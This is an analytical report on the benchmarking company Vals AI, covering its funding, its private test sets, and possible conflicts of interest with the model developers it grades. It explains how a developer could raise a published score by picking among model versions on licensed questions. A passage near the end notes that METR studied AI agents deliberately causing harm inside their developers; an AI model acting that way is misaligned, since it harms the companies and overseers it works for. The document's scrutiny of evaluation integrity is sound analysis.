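Investors have put about $45 million into the company. Sacra lists a $5 million seed round in April 2024 from 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, Sequoia Capital and Pear VC. Wellfound dates the round to July, and the company's description there of the amount as "mid-seven figures" is consistent with $5 million. In August 2026 Krishnan announced another $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures and NextLadder Ventures also took part. The new money bought 10% of the company if the valuation includes it, or about 9% if it doesn't.

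Krishnan also writes that revenue "has grown 8x compared with all of 2025", which could mean two things. Vals AI may have taken in eight times as much by mid-August as in all of 2025, which would put it on course for about 13 times the 2025 total by the end of December. Or its latest monthly revenue, multiplied by twelve, may be eight times the 2025 total, which would be considerably less impressive growth, though still impressive.

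The eightfold increase in revenue is hard to convert into dollars. GetLatka's *How Vals AI CEO Rayan K. grew to $1.3M revenue* gives a figure of $1.3 million, which would imply about $10.4 million after the increase and a valuation of about 38 times revenue. That revenue figure may be unreliable, because GetLatka also wrongly lists the company as having no outside funding and values it at $4 million, a hundredth of the figure Krishnan announced.

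Krishnan also says the number of customers has doubled, but not over what period. If it was the same period, the average customer now pays about four times as much. Existing customers may be running more tests, as Sacra expects, or a few very large contracts may have raised the average.

Vals AI doesn't publish its prices, its number of customers or, most importantly, the share of its revenue that comes from model developers. If 40 businesses each paid $100,000 and four model developers each paid $1.5 million, the developers would make up 9% of customers but provide 60% of revenue, and losing one would cut Vals AI's revenue by 15%. The public figures are also consistent with banks and hospitals providing nearly all the revenue.

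## Can Vals AI be neutral toward the developers it grades?

There is no public evidence that Vals AI has ever changed a score to please a customer. But it has financial reasons to keep model developers happy, and outsiders have few ways to check its work. It doesn't publish which developers pay it or on what terms, though doing so could reduce both problems.

### The company's case

8VC describes Vals AI as "a party with no model to sell". Vals AI runs every model itself, usually in a harness it controls, so developers can't choose settings that favor their own models. It keeps its test questions private and publishes error bars. It has also released Valkyrie, the software that runs its tests, so outsiders can check it for bugs.

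When Vals AI runs a benchmark three times, its error bar measures only how much the score varies between runs. If a model scores 64%, 65% and 66%, the standard error is about 0.6 points. But if the benchmark has 300 pass/fail questions, the random selection of questions adds a standard error of about 2.8 points. The published error bar leaves this out, so small leads can look more reliable than they are.

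Common settings can also suit some models better than others. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 34% on SWE-bench, barely more than half the score Moonshot had published, according to Vals AI's *Updates*. Vals AI found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, a common fault at "zero temperature", where a model always picks its most likely next word. Kimi K2 might have done better at another setting.

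Vals AI does publish results unfavourable to developers. xAI gave Vals AI early access to Grok 4 in July 2025, and Vals AI's first post praised the model's record scores on public maths and science tests. Two days later, Vals AI reported that Grok 4 had done worse than one of xAI's smaller, older models on two private legal benchmarks. It also called Claude Opus 4.1's results on its private tests "fairly mediocre".

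This is some evidence of independence, but it would be stronger if Vals AI had said which of these developers were customers. The company also sells private benchmarks, so it benefits commercially when models do well on public tests and badly on private ones. In another post on Opus 4.1, it took that gap as a sign that the field needs more private benchmarks.

### Three sets of questions

Most of Vals AI's own benchmarks have three separate sets of questions.

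| Set | Who can see it | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Public validation set | Anyone | Unrealistic or badly written questions, because outsiders can read the samples |
| Private validation set | Companies that buy a licence | Misleading internal tests, because the questions haven't leaked online |
| Private test set | Vals AI | Contamination of the published scores |

The test set isn't perfectly secret, because a developer's servers receive the questions whenever Vals AI tests a model hosted there. Vals AI presumably relies on the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. Vals AI limits the number of runs on its private sets, according to a16z, which doesn't say what the limit is. Limiting runs reduces this exposure and makes it harder for a developer to submit one version after another and learn from the scores.

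Vals AI says it gives licensees "statistical evidence" that the private validation set correlates with the test set, meaning models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. An earlier version of its page used the word "proof" instead. Neither version gives the size of the correlation. Without the correlation, the licence would be worthless to a developer, but the correlation also lets a developer use the licensed questions to raise its published score.

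### How a licence could raise a published score

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a new model, all about equally good overall, whose scores on the finance test set would differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. It licenses the private validation set, tests all ten versions and releases the best. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the two sets is 0.8, the developer's expected gain on the published test is

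0.8 × 1.54 × 2 ≈ 2.5 points

compared with choosing a version at random. Nobody has seen a test question. Finance Agent makes up 26.1% of the Vals Index, so the gain would add about 0.64 points to the developer's index score. In late November only 0.61 points separated first place from second.

The real gain could be smaller. Scores on two question sets can correlate strongly across dozens of very different models but only weakly across ten versions of the same one. A developer could also write its own practice questions, although it would have to guess what Vals AI's experts would ask.

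Training could add more than selection. In Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, which measures how well models do AI research without human help, each of 27 models had 30 hours to improve a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, at Finance Agent v2. They could use 27 public sample questions, the internet and $100 of help from other models. Vals AI then tested the resulting versions of Qwen on 126 questions that the 27 models hadn't seen. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score from 35.4% to 44.5%, but only seven of the 27 models raised it at all, and 18 lowered it.

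So a few sample questions can be enough to raise a score by nine points, though most attempts failed. A lab with a licence would have more questions, more time and human researchers, but its best model would probably have fewer easy faults to fix than Qwen did.

Krishnan would regard some of this as progress, since he writes in his essay on Vibe Code Bench that he would like to see the benchmark saturated one day. He believes strong results will translate into real usefulness, particularly because of the split between validation and test questions. The split supports part of this belief, because a model can't do well on new questions just by memorising old ones.

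But both sets share the same tools, style of question and method of grading. Claude Opus 5 found that Qwen left out a required detail in about 84% of its early attempts to retrieve information, and trained it to stop. Qwen may have learned to read a tool's instructions carefully, which would help at any bank, or it may have learned only how to use that one tool, which would help only on Vals AI's benchmark. The test set can't show which, because it uses the same tool. Krishnan would need to show that models that improve on his benchmark also improve at similar work in a different set-up.

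A ranking can be unfair if only some developers get to practise, even when the practice produces useful gains. This happened at Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes how undisclosed policies let a few favoured developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta also entered a different version of its model from the one it released. Nobody has shown that Vals AI does anything similar, and selling practice questions is less serious than letting developers choose which official result to publish. Still, Vals AI could mark the models whose developers hold a licence, so that readers can take this into account.

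### Developers as customers

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024), machine-learning researchers Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini made the general case against evaluators who keep their tests secret and also do business with model developers. They wrote mainly about Scale AI, which sold training data to developers and also ranked their models. They argued that such a company has an incentive to design tests that show off its clients' strengths. They also thought bias could arise without bad intent if the same experts wrote the training data and judged the results.

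Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies, using GPT-4o as the expert at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert at the other. They had each expert answer 10,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. Both experts then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39.1% of the time.

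The choice of judge mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which judge was biased. GPT-4o's nearly even split could have been fair, or it could have hidden a real lead for the copy that Claude had trained. The experiment also used models in place of the human experts, who might behave differently.

Vals AI isn't known to sell training data, so the criticism applies less directly to it than to Scale AI. Its rubrics also require less subjective judgment, since checking whether an answer contains the right revenue figure takes less of it than choosing the better of two essays. But the models that judge Finance Agent v2 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models Vals AI also grades. Using three judges reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own style, though it doesn't help xAI or Moonshot, which have no model among the judges.

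The financial incentive applies more directly. Vals AI could favour a customer without falsifying anything, because it makes many decisions that can reasonably go either way, such as which benchmark to build next, when to retire an old one, where to set the pass mark and how to weight the index. A developer that is a large customer would probably have more opportunities to argue for its preferred choice, and Vals AI's staff might be reluctant to upset it.

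Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and consider internal barriers like those banks use to separate departments with conflicting interests. Vals AI's methods page has no conflict-of-interest policy. Krishnan and Parham (2026), in *Vals Public Sector Memo*, write that the company works closely with the leading labs "while remaining independent". They don't explain how it stays independent or mention payment.

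Krishnan doesn't appear to have said publicly how Vals AI handles payments from developers it grades. At the company's Public Sector Summit in September 2026, he said its credibility had to come from the quality of its work and "our willingness to be clear about the model's limits". That is a good standard, but customers can't judge the quality of questions they aren't allowed to see. Glenn Parham, who runs Vals AI's public-sector work, acknowledged part of the problem when he asked in his account of the summit how someone should check that Vals AI is doing its job well.

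### Investors and partners

Some of Vals AI's investors have also backed developers that it grades. When xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, it named Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Sequoia Capital among its investors. a16z also led a funding round for the French developer Mistral in 2023. In its post about Vals AI, a16z doesn't mention its stakes in developers, though it links to a list of its investments.

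Shared investors seem a smaller risk than payment by developers. An investor with shares in several competing labs has no obvious favourite, and its stake in Vals AI would lose value if people stopped trusting the scores. Sequoia had already invested in both Vals AI and xAI when Vals AI published Grok 4's poor results on legal tasks. Vals AI could easily list these overlaps next to its rankings.

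CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, provided the computers for the Vals RSI Index. It benefits if people believe that AI research needs a lot of computing power, and it has sold capacity to some of the developers in the ranking, including OpenAI. Vals AI does disclose the arrangement by thanking CoreWeave on the results page.

Fireworks is a more direct case because it is both a partner of Vals AI and a subject of its evaluations. It hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and charges companies to use them. The jobs site Simplify describes the Fireworks partnership as a way for Vals AI to reach business customers. Fireworks (2026) attributes its growth partly to companies moving away from expensive closed models. The two companies also share an investor, since Sequoia led an earlier Fireworks funding round, according to Doolpa's *Fireworks AI*.

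In October 2026 Vals AI launched the Inference Provider Index, which compares companies that host the same models. AlphaSignal, a newsletter, reported these results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Host | Accuracy | Cost per task | Speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 73.0% | $0.36 | 103 |
| DeepSeek | 70.3% | $0.55 | 286 |
| Baseten | 68.9% | $0.59 | 316 |
| Together AI | 66.4% | $0.48 | 398 |

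Fireworks came first on accuracy and cost but last on speed. Its accuracy lead could be luck, since there were only 165 tasks and AlphaSignal says most differences in overall accuracy were within the error bars. On another model, MiniMax M3, Together AI was slightly cheaper than Fireworks. These mixed results don't suggest favouritism. Customers can check the costs and speeds against their own bills and logs, but accuracy on private questions is much harder to check.

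Another partner did badly on one of Vals AI's tests. The software company Cognition worked with Vals AI and Artificial Analysis to test Fusion, which pairs an expensive model with a cheaper one. According to Vynaris, a site that tracks AI prices, one pairing scored 6.4 points lower on Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark than the expensive model alone. That was the largest drop in the ten comparisons Cognition published.

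### Moody's, auditors and UL

a16z compares Vals AI to UL, auditors, and the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. It argues that sellers know more than buyers and have a strong incentive to present themselves well, so the market works better with a trusted third party.

Suppose a good model is worth $100 to a bank and a poor one $40, and half of the models on sale are good. A bank that can't tell them apart should pay no more than $70. The maker of a good model could charge up to $30 more if it could prove the model's quality, so it would gladly pay for a test. Buyers need the information too, but each would rather let another buyer pay for it. So the seller often pays the tester, even though it has an interest in the result.

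Credit ratings show what can go wrong when sellers pay to have their products graded. Banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also faulty computer models, competition for market share and a lack of staff.

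In some ways, Vals AI is in a better position than the credit rating agencies were. It can test a publicly available model whether or not the developer pays, and a business can try the model for itself within days. Investors in mortgage securities often didn't discover the securities' faults until years later. But developers can still shop around by citing whichever evaluator ranks them highest.

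Auditors and UL face more outside scrutiny than Vals AI does, which weakens its investors' comparison with them. Companies pay their own auditors, but US law restricts what else an auditor can sell to a public company it audits, and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. UL tests products against published standards, so critics can read the rules and dispute them. Vals AI has no regulator, and it can't publish its test questions without ruining them. An outside expert could inspect the questions in confidence, but Vals AI hasn't announced such a review.

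### Other ways to organise the testing

Guha and colleagues concluded that no single group has the money, expertise and incentives needed to test legal AI for the public. Vendors have money and skill but want to sell their products. Law firms know the work but would rather keep useful results from competitors. Academics are more independent but often can't get access to commercial tools, and journals usually expect them to publish their data, which then leaks into training sets. Governments have a duty to the public but lack technical staff.

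They propose a different arrangement for each level of funding:

- With a lot of money, a public body or a large non-profit would do everything itself. Their model is NIST, which has tested facial-recognition systems since 1994, using private data.
- With about a tenth as much, a consortium would divide the work. Public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, academics would design the tests, and law firms would provide money and expertise.
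- With less still, grants would pay for small studies, starting with tools that people use when they can't afford a lawyer.

A publicly funded tester wouldn't depend on sales to the developers it grades, which is its main advantage over Vals AI. The other two options, a consortium of law firms and academics with small grants, have more serious drawbacks. Law firms might steer the consortium toward their own needs or delay publication. Academics gain little from testing new models on an old benchmark, so small grants might not keep the results up to date. Vals AI has a commercial reason to keep testing, and it often publishes results soon after a model's release.

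Guha and colleagues don't consider for-profit evaluators like Vals AI separately. They briefly suggest that a public body could certify tests run by industry, an arrangement that might suit Vals AI. NIST would be a natural candidate because it already receives the company's benchmarks, but it hasn't said that it will audit the questions. Vals AI also lacks the kind of disclosure included in the paper, a competing-interest statement that one author advises companies working on language models and is a partner in a venture firm.

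METR has published clearer terms for its work with developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The developers could decide which confidential evidence METR made public but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. METR also stated that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report, so readers could tell whether missing evidence might have changed the findings.

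METR has also criticised a developer that gave it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample and the wording of the questions.

Vals AI could publish similar terms, stating whether a paying developer can see its results early, ask for changes or stop publication, and whether the staff who sell to labs have any say over the benchmarks. It could draw on AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's staff helped to write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

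METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse access next time. Vals AI depends less on permission because it can test most models as soon as they go on sale.
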